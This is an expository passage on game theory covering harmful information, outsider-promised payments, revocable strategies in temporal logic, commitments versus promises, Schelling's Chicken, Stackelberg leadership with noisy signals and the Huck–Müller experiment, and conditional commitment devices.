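Extra rows can hurt a player if others respond to them. A small game from Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, can illustrate this, although they use it for another purpose. Two people each choose between a fast and a slow service. Using the fast one alone is worth 6, and the slow one alone is worth 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much. Each cell gives her payoff and then his.

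| | he uses the fast service | he uses the slow service |
|---|---|---|
| she uses the fast service | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| she uses the slow service | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both expect her to use the fast service and him to use the slow one. Neither has a reason to change, and she gets 6. Now suppose she can see his choice before she makes her own, and he knows this. If he takes the fast service, she does best by taking the slow one, and he gets 6. If he takes the slow service, she will take the fast one, and he gets 4. So he takes the fast service, and her payoff falls from 6 to 4.

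She has nevertheless gained two options, "use the other service" and "copy him". The best payoff she can guarantee has also risen from 3 to 4, because she can now always use the service he doesn't. So a player can become more powerful by both standards and still do worse. In the general pattern described in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), seeing the first player's move hurts the second player if moving first is an advantage.

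The loss depends on his knowing that she can see his choice. If she watched him in secret, he would still use the slow service and she would still get 6. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, similarly argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. To isolate the effect of information, he places both situations within a larger game of incomplete information and shows that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium if only her information improves. In the service game, the other player's information changes too, because he learns that she can see his choice.

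Her loss also depends on what the two would otherwise have done. The game has another equilibrium, in which each chooses at random, using the fast service with probability 4/5. Each then expects a payoff of only 3.6, so being able to see his choice would help her even if he knew she could see it.

*Positive value of information in games* (2003) identifies a class of games without this conflict, in which everyone benefits from more information. These games have a single Pareto payoff profile, meaning only one set of payoffs that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another. The paper treats the classical theory of a single decision maker comparing sources of evidence as a special case. Conflict can also come from who shares what information. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, studies networks of players who care about coordinating with one another.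 These players may value shared information so differently that some lose when their neighbours know what others know.

### Payments nobody has to make

Monderer and Tennenholtz show how an outsider can steer the players in their game by promising them money. The outsider can't change the rules, remove anyone's options or make anyone pay, but she can see what the players choose, and they trust her to pay what she promises.

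She promises to pay the woman 10 if both players use the fast service, and to pay the man 10 if both use the slow one.

| | he uses the fast service | he uses the slow service |
|---|---|---|
| she uses the fast service | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| she uses the slow service | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

The fast service is now better for her whatever he does, since she gets 13 instead of 4 if he uses the fast service and 6 instead of 2 if he uses the slow one. The slow service is better for him whatever she does, since he gets either 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6, depending on her choice. So she uses the fast service and he uses the slow one. This outcome is not one of the two cells that carry a payment, so the outsider pays nothing.

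These promises change the payoffs in two cells without deleting a column, and both players remain free to choose either service. But if the woman is confident that the man won't take an option that is worse for him in every case, she can ignore the column in which he uses the fast service. The environment's promise to pay him then has almost the same effect for her as a promise from him not to use that service.

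Monderer and Tennenholtz work out the least an outsider must be ready to pay for any combination of choices z in a finite game. Let Uᵢ be player i's payoff, zᵢ her part of z, and z₋ᵢ everyone else's. If each player has at least two strategies, the price is

k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)].

This is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from z if the others stayed. The outsider can promise a player any amount for cases in which another player departs from z, since those cases will not arise. She has to pay only in z, where she must cover what each player gives up by staying. The price of having both players use the fast service is 2, since each gives up 1 by not switching. The price of having both use the slow service is 8, since each gives up 4. The price is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, because then no player gives up anything by staying.

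An outsider who thinks it unfair that one player gets 6 and the other 4 could aim for the equilibrium in which each player tosses a weighted coin, but each would then expect less than 4. She would do better to toss one fair coin to decide which player gets the fast service, since each would then expect 5. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that, with a suitable device for telling the players what to do, she can bring about any such coordinated equilibrium without expecting to pay anything.

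Promises can fail when they depend on something the outsider can't see. In another of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, a player privately learns which of two games she is in. The outsider wants her to choose U in one game and D in the other, but sees only the choice. Suppose the outsider promises x for U and y for D. Against one of the other player's moves, U gives her 0 and D gives her 7 in the game where she should choose U. In the game where she should choose D, U gives her 5 and D gives her 4. The promises must therefore satisfy both

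x ≥ 7 + y and 5 + x ≤ 4 + y.

The first inequality requires x to be at least 7 more than y, and the second requires x to be at least 1 less than y. No payments satisfy both, however much the outsider is willing to spend.

A designer who can change the game can also give players additional actions. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) shows that this can deal with collusion and multiple equilibria at no cost. The new actions add cells to the players' payoff tables and leave the payoffs in existing cells unchanged.

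### Promises one can take back

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the players believe the outsider completely, but her promise can work in the service game even if they doubt it. Suppose each player thinks the outsider would pay with probability r. If the man uses the fast service, the woman expects 3 + 10r from the fast service and 4 from the slow one, so she prefers the fast service if r is above 0.1. If the woman uses the slow service, the man expects 2 + 10r from the slow service and 6 from the fast one, so he prefers the slow service if r is above 0.4. Raising the promised payment from 10 to 100 would reduce his threshold to 0.04, as long as the larger sum didn't make the promise less believable.

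A promise does not increase what an agent can guarantee. If the other party in the handshake promises to reach out and keeps his word nine times in ten, the agent's empowerment and average attainable value rise, but she can still guarantee only x, because the column in which he holds back remains. Making him pay a deposit would not remove this column either. If he broke his promise, she would get his money instead of a handshake.

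Logicians have studied a closely related question about strategies. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) expresses what a group has a strategy to ensure over time, whatever the other agents do (*An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, 2014). Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga point out in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* that these strategies are revocable. When the goal itself contains a claim about what an agent can do, ATL evaluates that claim without holding her to the strategy she has chosen.

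The neighbour and his gate show what difference this makes. Consider the formula

⟨⟨neighbour⟩⟩ always (open ∧ ⟨⟨neighbour⟩⟩ next locked).

The formula means that the neighbour has a strategy that keeps the gate open forever, while at every moment he can lock it at the next. In standard ATL this can be true, because he leaves the gate open but the second part of the formula treats him as free to change his mind. If his strategy is irrevocable, the formula is false, since a man bound to leave the gate open can't also lock it. The kindly master's restraint is revocable, as in standard ATL. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) describes a later version of ATL that can express both cases, because agents can either keep or drop the strategies they chose earlier.

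Each column is a complete plan for the neighbour, including any change of mind. If he can take back his promise whenever he likes, "leave the gate open until Thursday, then lock it" is still a plan he could follow, so its column stays. If he must give a day's notice before taking it back, the promise deletes the columns in which he locks the gate without that notice. The traveller can then be sure of getting through today if he gave no notice yesterday, but she can't be sure of getting through next month.

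## What a commitment by the agent changes

When the neighbour promises to leave his gate open, he deletes a column from the traveller's table and a row from his own. Deleting a row can't give the neighbour a new guarantee, since adding a row never takes one away. It also doesn't give him a new distinct option, because any two remaining rows that differ in some column already differed there before the promise.

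A commitment can still reduce what the environment can change. If two columns e₀ and e₁ differ only in rows the agent has given up, then a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every option a she still has. The columns are now duplicates, so the environment has one fewer way to alter the result.

This may be worth very little. Suppose a warder can lock a cell door or leave it unlocked, and the prisoner can try the door or stay on his bunk. He gets out only if he tries the door and it is unlocked, so his table is the handshake table with "inside" for x and "outside" for y. If he vows never to try the door, it no longer makes any difference whether the warder locks it. But the vow gives the prisoner no new guarantee, since he could already ensure that he stayed inside.

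"Freedom from interference" therefore covers both what the agent can guarantee and how much the environment can still change. A promise can improve both, but a commitment by the agent can improve only the second.

| Effect on | Promise (deletes columns) | Commitment (deletes rows) |
|---|---|---|
| sets the agent can ensure | same or more | same or fewer |
| agent's distinct options | same or fewer | same or fewer |
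| environment's distinct moves | same or fewer | same or fewer |

The relation "freer from interference" does not distinguish a promise made to the agent from a vow made by the agent. It ranks the single cell above the handshake table because a promise leads from the table to the cell. The prisoner's vow leads to the same cell, so he also counts as freer from interference than before, even if the warder has promised him nothing.

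### Two commitments about a handshake

The handshake agent can commit to holding back or to reaching out. The figures below are again for the case where the other party reaches out half the time and doesn't change his behaviour in response.

| Measure | No commitment | "I will hold back" | "I will reach out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes she can ensure individually | x | x | none |
| Controllable sets | none | none | none |
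| Actual powers | {x}, {x, y} | {x} | {x, y} |
| Distinct options | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other party's distinct moves | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Empowerment in bits | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Average attainable value | 7/12 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worst-case value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Neither commitment improves any measure of what the agent can do. If she commits to holding back, she keeps her only guarantee, x, and the other party has nothing to decide. If she commits to reaching out, she gives up that guarantee and he alone decides the result, so her worst-case value falls to 1/3, the average of the lower of two random draws.

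She can't commit herself to a handshake (y). Garrabrant defines a commitment to a set of outcomes S as keeping only the options that ensure S, and none of her options ensures y, so committing to y would leave her with no rows. By reaching out, she commits herself only to not ensuring x.

She loses no guarantees by committing to hold back, because everything that could happen if she held back could also happen if she reached out. In general, a commitment preserves every ensurable set exactly when each deleted row contains all the outcomes of some remaining row. Any set that contains the deleted row then also contains the remaining row, so the agent can still ensure it.

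### Cake, pie, or ask Bob

In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant calls an agent who rules out an action in advance "a weaker agent that has fewer options." The weakness is hard to find in his example of Alice, who can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the choice to Bob.

| | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| choose cake | cake | cake |
| choose pie | pie | pie |
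| leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

If Alice commits to not asking Bob, the third row disappears and the two columns become duplicates. Her menu is now cake and pie, and she can still ensure either one. Her empowerment is still one bit, and her average attainable value is still 2/3, provided Bob's choice is independent of what she wants. There are morphisms in both directions between the two tables, so the strength relation ranks her the same before and after.

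Garrabrant reaches a similar result with his notion of a *subagent*, which covers both a member of a team and an agent who has made a commitment. Alice is a subagent of the team she forms with Bob. As a single agent, that team simply chooses between cake and pie, so its table is the same as Alice's menu after her commitment. The original Alice is therefore a subagent of the committed Alice. The committed Alice is also a subagent of the original Alice, so the commitment does not count as a loss under this relation.

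Alice does lose something on two measures. She has two distinct options instead of three, and {cake, pie} is no longer one of her actual powers. Her table has the same shape as the table for the robot that could delegate control of a warehouse gate, and the loss matters for the same reason. If Bob knows which dessert is fresh, Alice may have good reason to let him choose. Garrabrant compares Bob to a random bit that the environment can't see, and she loses less by giving up a random bit than by giving up an adviser.

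### One side's commitment is the other side's promise

Write C* for the table C with its rows and columns swapped. If B is the set of options that the agent keeps, then

(C after a commitment to B)* = C* after a promise of B.

The two sides of this equation are equal because crossing out some rows of the table and then transposing it gives the same result as transposing it first and then crossing out the corresponding columns.

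The handshake table is symmetric, so the earlier figures for promises also show how her commitments affect him. If she commits to reaching out, for example, he controls whether they shake hands.

Any general fact about promises is also a fact about commitments. A person never loses a guarantee by receiving a promise, so the other party, however hostile, never loses one when the agent makes a commitment. The agent never gains a new distinct option by making one. When the columns stand for the weather, the equation still holds, but nobody receives the promise.

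The equation concerns what the other party could do, whether or not he knows he could do it. If she secretly resolves to reach out, he can now ensure a handshake by reaching out too, but he can't know that this will work. Whether he learns of her commitment greatly affects how he acts, and some people make commitments for this reason.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1950s and in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain power over an opponent by binding herself. According to Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), he required that the commitment be irreversible and that she communicate it reliably to her opponent. His claim seems to conflict with everything above, since a commitment only deletes rows.

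The game of Chicken makes the conflict precise. A woman and a man drive head-on toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell gives her payoff and then his.

| | he swerves | he goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| she swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| she goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

She can guarantee herself at least −1 by swerving. If she commits to going straight, her guarantee falls to −10. But if he sees the commitment, he does better by swerving, which gives him −1 instead of −10 and gives her 1.

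Without commitments, in one equilibrium both drivers choose at random. If he goes straight with probability q, she expects −q from swerving and (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q from going straight. These are equal when q = 0.1, so she expects −0.1 either way. If she commits to going straight and he sees it, her expected payoff rises to 1, but her guaranteed payoff falls by 9.

The effect on him is just as odd. Before her commitment, he could prevent a crash by swerving but couldn't ensure one, because she might swerve. Once she is bound to go straight, he has full control over whether they crash, though he would never choose a crash. His guaranteed payoff is still −1, but his expected payoff falls from −0.1 to −1.

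The puzzle disappears if we distinguish having committed from being able to commit. Suppose that before the cars meet, she can throw her steering wheel out of the window, and he is sure to see it if she does. This gives her a third option. He can now make his choice depend on whether she throws the wheel out, so he has four plans. The table below shows only her payoffs.

| | always swerves | swerves unless she throws it | goes straight unless she throws it | always goes straight |
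|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the wheel and swerve | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| keep the wheel and go straight | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| throw the wheel away | 1 | −10 | 1 | −10 |

If we delete the last row, the first two columns become duplicates, and so do the last two. Merging the duplicates gives back the original game. By the definition used for the handshake, the driver who can throw her wheel away is therefore richer in options than the ordinary driver, so Schelling was right that there is power in being able to bind oneself. Once she has thrown the wheel away, only the last row remains, and she is poorer in options than either of those drivers.

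The extra row adds no ensurable sets, because it has the same two outcomes as the row above it. Her gain depends on predicting him. If she is confident that he won't choose to crash after seeing her throw the wheel away, she can ignore the second and fourth columns, and throwing it away gives her 1 in the other two. She gives up rows so that his own interests will rule out columns, much as an outsider's promised payments did in the service game.

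This also shows why both of Schelling's conditions matter. If she has a spare wheel, she can still swerve, and he may wait for her to do it. If he can't see what she has done, the last row is the same as the one above it.

The other driver may also be able to commit. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, study games in which each player can move in either of two periods. If one player moves early and the other waits, the one who waits can respond to the early move. They find that most equilibria with random choices are not viable in this setting. In Chicken, for example, if both drivers planned to wait and then choose at random, either could get 1 instead of −0.1 by committing early to going straight. But if both do this, they crash.

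### When it pays to move first

A leader can sometimes gain by giving up an option that is better for her whatever the other player does. Huck and Müller used such a game in an experiment, with payoffs in German marks. S stands for Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied markets in which one firm moves first, and C stands for Cournot, whose model has the firms choose at the same time.

| | follower chooses S | follower chooses C |
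|---|---|---|
| leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, C gives the leader more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and chooses C, so the leader gets 3.20. If the leader instead commits to S and the follower sees this before choosing, the follower does best with S, and the leader gets 4.80. However, the commitment lowers her guaranteed payoff from 3.20 to 1.60.

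The leader can do even better by committing to a random choice, if the follower can see the odds but not the result. When the leader is equally likely to choose S or C, the follower expects 2.80 from either reply. If the leader makes S slightly more likely, S becomes the follower's better reply, and the leader expects almost ½ · 4.80 + ½ · 6.40 = 5.60.

von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that this kind of leadership does not hurt. When a leader in a finite two-player game can commit to any odds, the payoffs she gets are at least as good as her payoffs in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. This includes equilibria in which a shared device tells the players what to do. The result fits the natural thought that she could always commit to the odds she would have used anyway. With three or more players, most of their conclusions no longer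 hold, as they report in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010).

A player who can commit only to a single move, and not to odds, can end up worse off by committing. In matching pennies, suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If both players toss their coins, each has an expected payoff of 0. A player who visibly commits to heads is certain to lose, which lowers her expected payoff from 0 to −1. If she commits to tossing her coin instead, her expected payoff stays at 0. To avoid the loss, she has to convince her opponent that she will toss the coin while hiding how it lands.

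When the best commitment is a definite choice, it often leads to a result that could have occurred without it. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that, in two-player games without certain ties, such a commitment and the follower's best reply form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader could gain by switching to another option while the follower's reply stayed the same, she could also gain by mixing in a little of that option without changing his reply, so the original commitment would not have been the best.

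In Chicken, for example, going straight is her best commitment, and "she goes straight, he swerves" is already an equilibrium. Throwing the wheel away gains her nothing if he was going to swerve anyway, but it settles which equilibrium they reach. In the market game, a definite commitment to S is not the best commitment, and "both choose S" is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

### If the follower may have misread the move

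Schelling's condition about communication is sensitive to small errors. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the follower misperceives the first move.

In the market game, suppose the follower gets a signal about the leader's choice that is wrong with a small probability ε. If he is certain that she has chosen S, he will treat a signal of C as a mistake and choose S anyway. But if he will choose S whatever the signal, she does better with C, which gives her 6.40 instead of 4.80. So there is no equilibrium in which she definitely chooses S. In the only equilibrium without random choices, she chooses C, he ignores the signal, and she gets 3.20, as if she had not moved first.

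van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out random choices. In the market game, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always chooses S after a signal of S, and after a signal of C he chooses S with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

Because the leader sometimes chooses C, a signal of C is no longer obviously a mistake. A follower who sees it should think the leader's two choices equally likely, so he is willing to choose at random. The leader expects 4.78 marks if the signal has a 1% chance of error, and 4.60 if it has a 10% chance. Both are close to the 4.80 she gets when he sees her choice perfectly.

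Neither side has settled on theoretical grounds which equilibrium to expect. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, except in games with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly survives when the noise is small. Schlag (2001) found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes he considered allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage.

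Commitment can lose its value even without noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* deals with followers who must give up a little of their payoff to see what the leader has done. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if followers could not look at all. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice has no reason to give up anything to see it, and a leader whom nobody watches has no reason to keep to her commitment. The paper also shows that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational.

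In early 1998, Huck and Müller had 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin play the market game for real money. Forty students played with perfect signals, forty with a 1% chance of error and forty with a 10% chance. Each kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote her choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside was correct. The follower made his choice before opening the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with a 10% chance of error.

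| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who chose S in the first round | Leaders who chose S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's argument fits the first round with 10% noise, when most leaders chose C, but not what leaders did with experience. Followers mostly trusted the signal. They chose C only 16 of the 212 times they saw a signal of S in the noisy versions. Leaders learned this and committed to S. Oddly, they used their advantage more often with 1% noise than with perfect signals. Huck and Müller thought the students with perfect signals had understood the game by the second round and were switching out of boredom.

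The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens's prediction about leaders, since Huck and Müller could not reject the predicted probability of 1 − ε in the final rounds. Followers saw too few signals of C for a good test of their behavior. The game also gave each player only two choices, and its payoffs were designed to limit the role of fairness. In *Stackelberg beats cournot* (2001), Huck, Müller and Hans-Theo Normann studied markets and found that play departed considerably from the theory. They attributed this to followers' dislike of ending up with less than the leader. Followers who will give up some of their own payoff to punish the leader do not respond to her commitment as she expected.

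### "I will if you will"

All these commitments are unconditional, but a commitment can also depend on what others do, as when a shop advertises a price of $500 and offers to match any competitor. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, note that such offers can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. No seller can win customers by undercutting the others, because they have all promised to match any lower price.

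Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment, instead of to the action that results from it. They call such a commitment a *device*. A device must specify an action for every device the other player might choose, so any two devices lead to a definite result.

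Their example is a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. Each does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. Each can act for themselves, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gains nothing, because the other's flexible lawyer then becomes aggressive too.

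Kalai and colleagues require commitment devices to be voluntary, so either player can still play the original game and keep her choice private. With this condition, they prove that any finite two-player game has a set of devices whose equilibria give every pair of payoffs the players can reach by coordinating their choices, provided each player gets at least as much as she could when the other tries to minimize her payoff.

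If both drivers in Chicken use the device "swerve if the other has this device, and otherwise go straight", they both swerve and get 0. A driver who refuses the device can get at most −1, because the other then goes straight. Both swerving isn't an equilibrium of the ordinary game, since each driver would want to go straight if the other swerved. Conditional commitments greatly widen what the drivers can agree on, but they don't ensure a good result. The theorem also allows an equilibrium in which the drivers crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve, so that each expects −1.

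Some agreements also need a fair lottery. Suppose two people can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. If exactly one person fought, and each was equally likely to be that person, each would get 5 on average. Devices can arrange this by having each person secretly choose 0 or 1. One person fights if the numbers match, and the other fights if they differ. Either person can keep the odds even by tossing a coin to choose her number, whatever the other person chooses.

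The devices in the proof are mathematical constructions, and Kalai and colleagues leave open which of them would be natural in practice. For the handshake, one natural device would be a commitment to reach out only if the other party has made the same conditional commitment. In the finer version of the table, where an ignored offer counts as a separate outcome, the agent risks being ignored if she reaches out and rules out a handshake if she holds back. With the conditional commitment, she avoids that risk and can still shake his hand.
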